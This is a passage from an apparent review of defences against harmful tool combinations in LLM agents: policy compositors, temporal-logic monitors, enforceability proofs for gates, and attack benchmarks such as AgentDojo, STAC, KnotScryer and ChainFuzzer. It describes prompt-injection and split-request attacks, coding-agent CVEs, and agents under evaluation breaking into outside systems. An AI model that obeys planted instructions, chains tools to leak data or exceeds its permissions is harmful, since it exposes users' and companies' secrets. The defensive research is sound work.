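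In tests on AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the rate of successful attacks from 16.66% to 1.16%, but task completion also fell, from 63.48% to 56.78%. The drop was much larger in banking, from 78.99% to 41.30%, and in Slack, from 65.69% to 11.76%. The paper's table gives a false-alarm rate of 3.66% and a detection rate of 95.75%, but its text gives a false-alarm rate above 30%, a detection rate of about 82% and no successful attacks. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the figures can't establish that dependency graphs block less legitimate work than simple labels.

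A graph of tool calls can also miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent runs a script, the trajectory may record only that the script ran. In *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, Wei, Shen and colleagues join the logs of several agents to the operating system's record of files and network connections. In their one case study, the combined record exposes a script that sends a private key to an outside server, but they report no detection or error rates.

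### Merging policies before a session

A third design, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, works both before and while the agent runs (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*). Every tool has a written policy, and the compositor merges the policies of the tools chosen for a session. The values below are invented for the office agent.

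| Setting | `read_contracts` | `send_email` | Merging rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Confidential | Internal | Highest | Confidential |
| Ban on sending data outside | Yes | No | Yes if any tool has it | Yes |
| Permitted networks | Office | Office, internet | Networks shared by all | Office |
| Longest session | 8 hours | 48 hours | Shortest | 8 hours |

The policies also set specific security controls to allow, restrict or deny, and the strictest setting applies. Adding a tool can never loosen the result, because an extra value can't lower a maximum or raise a minimum, and an extra set can't enlarge an intersection.

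The compositor merges the whole collection at once because checking pairs isn't enough. Suppose one tool may run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Each pair of tools shares a network, but no network is common to all three.

After merging, the compositor may refuse to start the session, and it would reject the office agent in either of its two modes. The default mode rejects any tool that isn't cleared for the most sensitive data in the collection. The more permissive mode drops that requirement but still blocks combining an outgoing tool with one that handles confidential data.

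If a session starts, the software keeps a label that records the highest sensitivity level of anything the agent has opened and any ban on sending it outside. The level can't be lowered, or a ban removed, until the session ends. If the label includes a ban and the agent then requests a tool that sends data outside, the software blocks the call and ends the session. The Northgate contract would need to carry this ban, because the run-time checks don't block a call based on sensitivity level alone.

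Schneider and colleagues tried the merging rules on 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

| Combinations refused | Default mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Groups of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures show how much the system can exclude. The email policy clashes with all fifteen others in both modes, so an agent with that email tool could have no other tool from the catalogue. The figures describe one catalogue, though, and don't measure how many attacks the system would stop.

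The paper supports the run-time half with three worked scenarios and no attacks on a running agent. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and then salary data that must not be sent outside, and the software stops it from uploading a file. Under the paper's own merging rules, the compositor should already have refused to combine the salary database tool with the upload tool.

Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but can't recover data after a leak. This is a good reason to start with strict settings, but a weaker one for keeping them if nobody can build a useful assistant under them.

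### Writing rules about history

Labels record where data has been. Other rules concern events, such as whether somebody approved an action before the agent took it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five such rules in a temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order and timing of events. The rule for deletions is:

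□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

In words, somebody must approve each destructive action before the agent takes it. The other four rules require approval before the agent switches off a protection, commits money, sends data outside, or changes the settings of a device or system. An existing program, MonPoly, can check a log against such formulas, so a company doesn't need to write new checking code for each rule.

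Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded trajectories instead of running agents. The trajectories came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks made of calls that look harmless individually.

| Recorded trajectories | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC attacks, at the harmful last step | 71.8% (347 of 483) |

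The false alarm rate was highest in banking, where the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The false alarms arise because an AgentDojo user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the recordings contain no approvals of particular actions. The deletion rule therefore flags every deletion, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would work as well. In STAC, only 0.6% of the recordings contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, 52.5% contain an approval before a change to the customer's records, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks on which to measure detection.

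Checking earlier actions reduced false alarms where the recordings contained the relevant history, but it also reduced detection. One refined rule flags a bank transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared in the user's earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The samples were small, with 25 and 46 harmless runs respectively, but false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled recordings from all the available models.

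The email rule would probably miss the office leak. It counts an address as known if it was in the sender field of an earlier message, and the stranger's own message meets that condition. To do better, the monitor would need a record of whether the company had dealt with him before that morning. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve facts about each event, including its time, the source of the data, any approval, the session, and the state of the system before and after. They add that a monitor should accept a value as known only if it came from a lookup the agent actually made.

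If the log recorded times, a rule could require consent less than 24 hours old, so the agent could export a file 12 hours after the manager agreed but not 48 hours after. None of the attack collections records times, so the researchers tested this rule on logs they wrote themselves, and MonPoly handled it correctly.

### What a gate can enforce

A gate is a check that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which policies such a gate can guarantee. Its example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies: it must not send personal information to an unapproved address, transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user withdraws its access.

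Ray counts a gate as enforcing a policy if it never lets a violation through and never blocks a sequence that complies. He proves that a gate can do this only if two conditions hold, and that any policy meeting both is enforceable:

1. Every violation becomes definite at some particular call. Exceeding a transfer limit qualifies, because one transfer takes the total over it.
2. The gate's memory is sufficient to tell whether the calls so far comply. In Ray's model, the memory holds the current stage of the rule, a fixed number of stored values, and a counter for each recipient.

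The gate works out what its memory would contain after the proposed call and refuses the call if the result breaks the policy. For the transfer limit, it stores the amount already sent to a recipient that day (spent) instead of the whole trajectory, and allows a new transfer v only if spent + v ≤ limit. The proof assumes that the gate always gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information.

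Checking the rules themselves is harder. Before installing a rule, a company might want to know whether it could ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so answering the question for every rule would require deciding whether any given program ever stops, which is undecidable. The gate can still apply such a rule to each call, but there is no general method for finding the useless rules in advance.

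The problem becomes decidable if counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. Once a counter has passed the largest number in the rules, its exact value no longer matters, so the checker has a finite number of cases to examine. This restricted language can still express spending limits, quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending after access ends.

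### When the gate acts too late

Some policies fail Ray's first condition. His example is a policy that requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment and the confirmation never comes, the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation. A gate could enforce a weaker rule that refuses a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first, but one payment could still go unconfirmed.

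The same difficulty arises whenever a step is harmless only because of what should follow it. Suppose the agent deletes a supplier's old record to replace it, then reads an untrusted file, and the gate refuses the call to create the new one. Each decision follows the rules, but the company has lost the record. A plan checked in advance could have required the agent to create the new record first. Ending the whole session, as the compositor does, makes unfinished work like this more likely.

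The timing is better for leaks, because the harm usually happens at the call that sends the data. In the replayed AgentDojo attacks, the five rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%. In STAC, the alarm came only at the last step in 61.5% of cases. A gate that checks each call before it runs could still stop the attacks flagged only at the final call, but a system that reads the log afterwards would be too late.

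Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. After a refusal, one agent might give up and another might try a different harmful action. Ray proves that two such agents can produce identical recordings when no gate is present, so recordings alone can't show how well a gate will work. This limits what anyone can conclude from Kekatos and colleagues' replays, and from Shavit's tests of intent graphs, which also used recorded runs.

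Ray therefore ran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, for 949 tasks in each condition. The gate used a language model to judge each call.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| Stricter gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Lighter gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The lighter gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as evidence that blocking can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some could also be due to chance, if the agent behaves differently each time it runs.

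### Rules that somebody must write

A gate can judge the trajectory only by the rules people have given it. In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks ended in an action that none of Kekatos and colleagues' five rules covered, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar. The rules also detected only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, another collection, where the harm often lies in the meaning of the text, as with dangerous advice.

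A language model can judge meaning, but not reliably enough to give Ray's guarantee. He tested 23 models on 132 short instructions and set each model's threshold to limit the share of violations it would miss. With a target of 5%, every model had to block everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better models missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The instructions were single sentences without the trajectory, so a model with the full history might do better.

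Supporters can fairly reply that taint labels need much less foresight than a list of dangerous sequences. Fides's two rules don't refer to contracts, inboxes or calendars, so they would apply to new tools and to sequences of calls that no analyst had imagined, as long as the tools' data had the right labels. A search of the graph before deployment needs similar labels for its sources and sinks, so both approaches require this work.

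Someone still has to supply the labels. Developers know their own tools best, but Schneider and colleagues expect them to write policies that let those tools run freely, so they recommend that a central security team set minimum levels and audit the results. Labels inferred automatically can be too strict or too permissive. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers from its address lines, which makes the label too strict if someone has since shared the email more widely. The label could also be too permissive. If the Northgate contract had arrived as an attachment from the supplier's sales office, the same method would count that office among its readers, and the permitted-readers rule would let the agent send the file back there even if the manager had since added her private notes to it.

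## Whether the combination or the planted instruction is at fault

All these defences reduce the useful work an agent can do, so it matters whether combinations of permitted actions are the problem. Most demonstrated leaks start with a prompt injection or a tool with overly broad permissions. One side concludes that developers should fix those faults and nobody needs a theory of combinations. The other side thinks the harm comes from how harmless parts combine and would remain even if every part were sound.

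Both sides can explain the office leak, because the agent sends the contract only when the stranger's extra line is present and `send_email` is available. KnotScryer's email test also fits both views, since the attack needed both the phishing email and the sending skill. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes tools that each comply with security policy but form a leak path when an attacker manipulates the agent into chaining them. The two sides disagree about what happens when there is no such attacker.

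### Who wants the harm

Three kinds of case need separate evidence.

| Case | Office example | Would blocking injections prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction: an outsider puts an instruction in something the agent reads | The stranger's email asks for the Northgate contract | Yes |
| Split request: the user wants the harm and asks for it in pieces | A dishonest manager has the agent summarise Northgate's prices, then email the summary to a friend at a competitor | No |
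| Accident: nobody wants the harm | The manager asks the agent to get quotes from Northgate's rivals and give them any useful background, and it tells them Northgate's prices | No |

The accident uses the same route from `read_contracts` to `send_email` as the original leak, but some defences against the leak would miss it. Fides's trusted-action rule would allow the email because the agent has read nothing untrusted, but its permitted-readers rule would block it because the rivals are not permitted to read the contract. The hyperedge for the office leak requires outside text, so an analyst who wants to cover accidents must add a second one without that requirement.

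### Planted instructions in coding agents

Planted instructions have by far the most evidence against them, including the attacks on AgentDojo and on KnotScryer's 612 chains. They still work on some recent models. In *Bad Memory* (2026), one attack that led agents to use a tool without authorisation succeeded in 70% of runs with a Claude Opus model and 50% with GPT-5.5. The rate fell to 0% for both when a different attack came first, possibly because the earlier attempt made the models suspicious.

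Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, found planted-instruction attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He tested the attacks on the vendors' own code repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. Novee presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and blames the way the surrounding software's decisions combine.

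He describes two such decisions. The software approves a command because it looks safe, and later publishes the command's output because that is the default. Together these decisions can expose a secret, even though each is defensible alone. A command that only reads can't damage anything, and a bot on a public project is supposed to post replies.

The vendors' advisories describe simpler faults. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, Claude Code had approved a whole website in advance for its page-fetching tool, including pages that an attacker could control. An attacker could use requests to that site to send out data, but doing so reliably required getting untrusted content into the agent's prompt. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), classifies it as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs". The fault was a single over-broad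 permission, which Anthropic has since fixed.

Google's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0 and credits Meged and another researcher. It covers two faults in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. When the program ran unattended, it trusted the settings in whatever folder it was working on, and one of its modes ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. The second fault is an ordinary bug that a tester could find by trying a forbidden command.

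The OpenAI case fits Meged's argument best. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that an attacker's text could persist in an instruction file that one workflow stage could write to and later stages would read. OpenAI responded by separating the stages in its own repository and documenting the file as untrusted input. Underhill's account is a trade-press summary and cites no OpenAI advisory.

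The advisories therefore neither confirm nor rule out the approve-and-publish chain. Underhill writes that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the CVE number, so the chain may have been among the earlier findings. Meged says that each patch closed one hole and he then found another. This suggests that fixing parts individually may not be enough, although ordinary software also needs repeated patches.

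The Anthropic flaw also shows that advice to fix the over-broad tool is incomplete. Approving a website that anyone can publish on does little harm if the agent has no secrets, but it becomes dangerous when the same agent can read credentials and untrusted text. A developer often can't tell whether a permission is too broad without looking at the agent's other permissions, and a graph is meant to show them together.

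### Harmful requests in pieces

*STAC*, the collection that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, tests split requests. Li, He and colleagues (2025) generated its 483 cases, each a chain of two to six tool calls that ends in harm. In one, the agent compresses a patent application, deletes the original and then deletes all compressed files. The last call destroys the document only because the first two left the compressed copy as the only one.

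Li and colleagues used software to check that the chains worked in simulated environments. GPT-4.1 then rated each tested agent's progress towards the harmful goal on a seven-point scale, and only the top score counted as success. Across eight models, the average success rate was 80.0% after one attempt at the last step and 91.2% after three. The lowest final rate was 77.8%, for Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the ability to finish the task. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and was one of the tested agents, so its ratings are not an independent check.

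A comparison within the study weakens the claim that the combination is at fault. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried a single request for the final goal, without the earlier steps. That succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the chains. Splitting the request raised the success rate, but these models usually did the harmful thing without it.

The models tested in STAC date from 2025 or earlier, and *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting multi-step attacks, still relies on STAC's GPT-4.1 result. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on somewhat newer models, with an attacker that adapted its requests throughout. The table compares this attack with two others.

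| Model | User persuades the agent to do the whole harmful task | User splits the task into harmless-looking calls | Outsider plants the task in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The Claude row is the best available evidence that resisting injections doesn't solve the problem of split requests, but the model didn't resist every injection. Attacks that planted false memories through content still succeeded against it 38.8% of the time. The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the effect of splitting, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for split requests and only seven for persuasion. Neither STAC nor AgentLAB includes a model released in 2026.

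Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested some newer Claude models on requests to download and run a program. Given a direct request, Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials and completed it in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers changed only which skills were installed, compliance was highest with no skills, at 17 of 18 trials. This is probably because an agent with a command line can already download and run programs without any skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends on the model.

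How much split requests matter also depends on the user's own authority. The dishonest manager could email Northgate's prices herself, so keeping the agent from doing it protects the company only a little. Restricting the agent matters more when a customer is talking to a company's service agent, because that agent can open records and issue refunds that the customer can't.

### Harm that nobody intends

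Accidents would be the strongest support for the view that combinations are at fault, but there is the least evidence about them. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. Its main part has 150 cases, each pairing a skill that only finds things with a skill that changes them. For example, one skill might list the devices on a network and the other might switch devices off. The cases cover access permissions, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled tasks. Xie and colleagues limited what each skill could do alone, but they say little about how they chose the skills, so the results don't show how often people install such pairs.

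Each case ran five times under each condition in a mock environment. A run counted as harmful only if the first skill found a target, the second acted on that same target, and the environment recorded the change. The neutral requests described an ordinary task and included no instruction to form a harmful chain, while the explicit requests included instructions to use both skills and carry out the action.

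| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills, neutral request | Both skills, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
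| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The finding skill alone necessarily scored 0% for every model, because it can't change anything. The acting skill's rates were low largely because the scoring requires a target that the finding skill has found. The jump from 1.4% to 33.6% is therefore partly a result of how the scoring was defined. The differences between models are more informative. The two Claude models almost never formed the chain, whereas GPT-5.5 did so about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4.

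It is also unclear whether these were accidents. Explicitly telling the agent to carry out the action raised the average by only 2.3 percentage points. This may be because agents readily form such chains unprompted, or because the neutral requests already implied the change. The log records changes, but not whether a real user would have objected to them.

The other two parts of the study provide less evidence about combinations. In one, a reviewing skill endorsed another skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The endorsement raised the average installation rate across five models from 1.1% to 83.9%. But the endorsed skill was itself harmful, so a reliable check of that skill alone would have prevented the damage.

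The last part tested whether background information makes agents approve risky requests. Approvals rose from 15.7% with unrelated information to 27.0% with a related task description, the 72% relative increase that Xie and colleagues highlight. In that condition, no skill passed anything to another. In a stricter subset of 52 cases, they also tested a skill that passed plain findings to the deciding skill. Agents approved 14.6% of requests with unrelated information, 18.4% with plain findings, and 35.1% with the task description. The rate was 39.6% when the first skill gave stronger advice, so the wording of the advice seems to matter more than the presence of a second skill.

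Other evidence is indirect. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) includes 124 skills that can work safely when the user gives clear, limited permission, but become dangerous when the request is ambiguous or the agent goes beyond it. This shows that ordinary misunderstandings can cause harm without an attacker, but the risk comes from individual skills rather than combinations of them. Some of the 2026 incidents in which agents under evaluation at AI laboratories broke into outside systems may also be indirect evidence, since nobody had told the agents to attack those systems.

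There is little evidence on accidents, but that doesn't show they are rare. Security benchmarks mostly measure attacks, and a manager whose agent reveals a supplier's prices may never find out.

### Testing the same tools without an attacker

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same tasks in four conditions.

| Tools | With planted instructions | With planted instructions fully blocked |
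|---|---|---|
| A set that a graph marks as unsafe | Covered by many existing tests | Almost untested |
| The same set with one necessary tool removed | Covered by a few tests, such as KnotScryer's email pair | A baseline for ordinary mistakes |

To test whether a combination of permitted actions causes harm without a planted instruction, researchers could write every email, document and web page themselves and leave out any hidden instructions, so they wouldn't need a perfect injection filter. People who don't know which tools the agent had could then judge whether the user would have objected to the result. Researchers could start with little effort by checking AgentDojo's attack-free runs for unwanted disclosures or deletions.

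If the unsafe set caused no more harm than the baseline once the planted instructions were removed, developers could reasonably concentrate on resisting injection, at least for users they trust. If it still caused more harm, better resistance to injection would not be enough, and operators would have reason to search for dangerous combinations even when all of an agent's input is trustworthy.

The experiment would have to be large, because even rare accidents matter for an agent that works all day. If no accident occurs in n independent runs, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 formed no harmful chain in its 750 runs with neutral requests, which would put its rate below 0.4% if the runs were independent. They were five repetitions of 150 cases, so the upper limit is higher. Even at 0.4%, an agent handling 250 such tasks a day would average about one accident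 a day.

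## How accurate the graphs are

Acting on a graph's findings usually means giving up a useful tool, so an operator needs to know how many of the findings are real. An operator who gets no findings needs to know how many dangerous combinations the search would have missed. Precision and recall measure these two things:

precision = real findings / all findings

recall = real findings / all harmful combinations

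Researchers can estimate a program's precision by testing the combinations it reports. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the harmful combinations the program should have reported.

### KnotScryer's 612 chains

KnotScryer flagged 612 chains as dangerous among 13,598 skills labelled clean. Li and colleagues attacked all 612 chains in three agent frameworks, each running three language models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent read attacker-controlled content through a chain's first skill and then ran its last skill.

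| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The chains' average success rate was 79.2%. With any one model, at most 2.8% of chains failed in all three frameworks, so hardly any were impossible to carry out. But the choice of framework made a large difference. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average to a gateway between the agent and its skills, and to its protection against some network requests. Neither explains why Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable in OpenClaw.

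A chain counted as successful if either of two attempts worked. Li and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because further attempts might expose more chains. This is correct for whether a chain can ever work, but the rates are too high for an operator who wants to know how often a single attack would succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If all chains are equally reliable, a rate of 79.2% implies a p of about 54%. If some chains always work and the rest never do, the average value of p is 79.2%. The average success rate for a single attempt should therefore be between 54% and 79%.

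The tests also assume that the victim has installed the right skills. A real attacker, unlike the attacker in the email test, would often have to guess which skills the victim has. Li and colleagues don't report how often people install any of these combinations, so 79.2% is not an estimate of the danger to a typical ClawHub user.

### Comparison with coarser methods

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods on 1,062 popular skills to test whether it helps to require that the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input. Tag-match gives each skill coarse risk labels and links every skill labelled as a source to every skill labelled as a sink. Graph-only links every output to every input that accepts its type of data.

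Tag-match produced 829,462 associations and graph-only produced 1,047,207 edges, while KnotScryer produced 13 candidate chains. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a chain is the result of searching through edges. KnotScryer's own graph had about 154,000 edges, 85.3% fewer than the graph-only version, and its search for policy violations reduced these to the 13 chains.

Li and colleagues also drew 500 candidates at random from each simpler method and attacked them in all three frameworks, using GLM-5.1. The table shows how often the attacks worked.

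| Method | Hermes | OpenClaw | OpenCode | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-match | 40.8% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| Graph-only | 44.0% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| KnotScryer | 92.2% | 71.7% | 93.0% | 85.6% |

The tag-match and graph-only samples came from the popular skills, whereas KnotScryer's figures cover its 612 chains from the whole collection. A fairer comparison uses the 13 chains that KnotScryer found among the popular skills, all of which worked in at least one framework. By the same measure, tag-match's success rate is between 40.8%, if every candidate that worked in another framework also worked in Hermes, and 49.4%, if none did. For graph-only the range is 44.0% to 54.6%. On this comparison, KnotScryer is about twice as precise as the other two methods, instead of five times.

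The same samples suggest that KnotScryer misses many real chains. Tag-match did worst in OpenCode, with 8 successes in 500. At that rate, about 13,000 of its 829,462 associations would work. In Hermes, the figure would be about 338,000. KnotScryer found 13 chains among the same skills. The comparison is rough, because an attack counted as successful once the agent ran the last skill, even if the result would have harmed nobody, and some associations may be duplicates. But even if only one in a hundred of the 13,000 were distinct and harmful, there would be about 130 real chains, ten times as many as KnotScryer reported.

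Li and colleagues' ablation, in which they removed one condition at a time and rebuilt the graph, points the same way.

| Version of KnotScryer | Change in edges | Candidate chains | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 13 | 85.6% (from the 612 chains) |
| Without the visibility condition | +438.4% | 126 | 40.0% |
| Without the controllability condition | +83.9% | 103 | 33.2% |

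They conclude that both conditions are necessary because removing either one sharply lowers the success rate. However, 40.0% of 126 is about 50 working chains, and 33.2% of 103 is about 34, so each condition removes some chains that agents can carry out along with many false alarms. One possible reason for the loss of working chains is that an agent with access to files can open a local log that KnotScryer treats as invisible.

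The paper doesn't give the values of KnotScryer's limits on path length, findings and edges, so their effect on recall is hard to judge. Li and colleagues think recall can't be quantified because the set of working chains depends on the agent, the model, the task and the attack. No single figure would therefore apply to all agents, but researchers could still estimate recall for a particular framework, model and attack.

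### Chains that contain a flagged skill

Li and colleagues compared the 612 chains with the labels that Cisco's scanner gives to individual skills. Their figures support a weaker claim than the one they make, that the chains are invisible to scanners that check one skill at a time.

| Cisco's labels for the skills in the chain | Chains |
|---|---|
| All safe | 84 |
| At least one unsafe | 522 |
| Missing or incomplete | 6 |

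A user who refused to install any skill that Cisco's scanner flagged would have avoided 522 of the chains, or 85%, without a graph.

Some chains would contain a flagged skill by chance. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner fails 16.74% of skills, compared with 41.93% for ClawHub's own scanner. At Cisco's rate, about 31% of two-skill chains and 42% of three-skill chains would contain a flagged skill by chance. The actual share is 86% of the chains with complete labels. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different collections and one flagged skill may belong to many chains. It still suggests that the scanner flags something these chains have in common, perhaps the ability to run commands or send data.

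Li and colleagues answer that an alert about one skill doesn't show the route from source to sink. This is a good argument for the graph, because a user who knows the route can break it without giving up either skill. Refusing every flagged skill can also mean giving up many skills. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), NVIDIA's SkillSpector advises against installing up to 45.8% of the skills analysed.

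The figure of 84 depends heavily on which scanner assigns the labels. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three. Passing the scanners also doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. In *After the Party* (2026), a weighted 24.16% of the listings that no scanner had flagged should have been flagged under the study's reference standard. Some of KnotScryer's chains may therefore contain a skill that is unsafe by itself.

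Combinations can be dangerous even when none of their parts looks suspicious. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran five single-tool scanners on 32 tools that agents could combine to cause harm, and none flagged any of the tools. But they built their test around harmless tools, so it doesn't show how common such combinations are in a marketplace.

### Testing candidates by running them

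Running an agent can show whether a path in the graph works in practice. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, present a program that does this for agents whose source code is available. It works in three stages:

1. It finds tools in which an input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards chains that no plausible task would use.
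2. It writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, compares the agent's trajectory with the intended one, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
3. It adds a harmful test input and checks automatically whether that input reaches or affects the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, the program varies the input and tries again.

Wu and colleagues applied ChainFuzzer to 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools. It extracted 2,388 candidate chains and found reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, 302 of which required more than one tool. The whole test took 68 hours.

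To measure false alarms in the graph, the researchers checked 200 chains by hand. They confirmed 714 of 740 edges (96.5%), and every edge was correct in 183 of the chains (91.5%). This shows that data can usually pass along the edges ChainFuzzer identifies, but not that the result is harmful. There were far fewer confirmed vulnerabilities than chains, although several chains may lead to the same vulnerability.

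An unconfirmed chain may still be a real vulnerability. ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities with the varied inputs but only 132 without them, so the count depends on how thorough the testing is. Missing credentials or a blocked network connection can also make a real vulnerability look harmless during a test. Wu and colleagues don't estimate how many dangerous chains ChainFuzzer missed.

A confirmed finding can also be less serious than it sounds. For command execution, which makes up 121 of the 365 findings, the automatic check requires only that the test input influence the command, not that it cause damage. In 225 of the 365, the harmful input came from the user, who may already have the right to run commands on the machine. In the other 140, it came from outside content, which is the danger in the office example.

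*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm in ordinary requests to personal assistants. A language model lists each tool's effects, possible harms and preconditions (what must be true before the tool can run). A program then draws an edge from one tool to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. For example, it connects a tool that creates documents to one that shares them, because a document must exist before it can be shared. The graph covers 914 tools from 30 simulated services and has 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of the possible connections.

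The program picks a tool that could cause a given harm and builds a path by following randomly chosen edges backwards from it. A language model then writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which following the path might cause the harm. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to resolve a billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The agent posts the customer's contact and payment details in a Slack channel that an outside collections company can also read.

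Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios on each of four models. Two other models judged the results, and a scenario counted as harmful only if both agreed.

| Model tested | Both judges found harm | At least one judge found harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The strict rule classes 192 of the 1,000 scenarios as harmful, and the looser rule classes 431. Jung and colleagues read all 192 and found no sign that the program had exploited flaws in the judges, but they don't report an independent count of false positives. STAC's method, in which a language model proposes its own chains, produced 105 harmful results under the strict rule, fewer than the graph's 192.

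These results come from a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.8 designed the scenarios, invented the tools' responses and was one of the models tested. A real service might refuse a call that the simulation allowed. The simulated user kept sending follow-up messages, adapted to the agent's replies, until harm occurred or the turns ran out. Both judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of scenarios. The paths are possible in the simulation, but an ordinary user might rarely trigger them.

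### Wrong descriptions and labels

Even a perfect search can't find a path if the graph lacks one of its edges, which can happen when a tool's description leaves out an effect. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file, but whose code also sends a usage record, including the length of the text, over the network. The researchers added this function themselves to imitate a recent leak. Their program reads a tool's source code, traces it to operations that write files or contact the network, and summarises those effects. An auditor could build a graph from these summaries without trusting the tools' descriptions.

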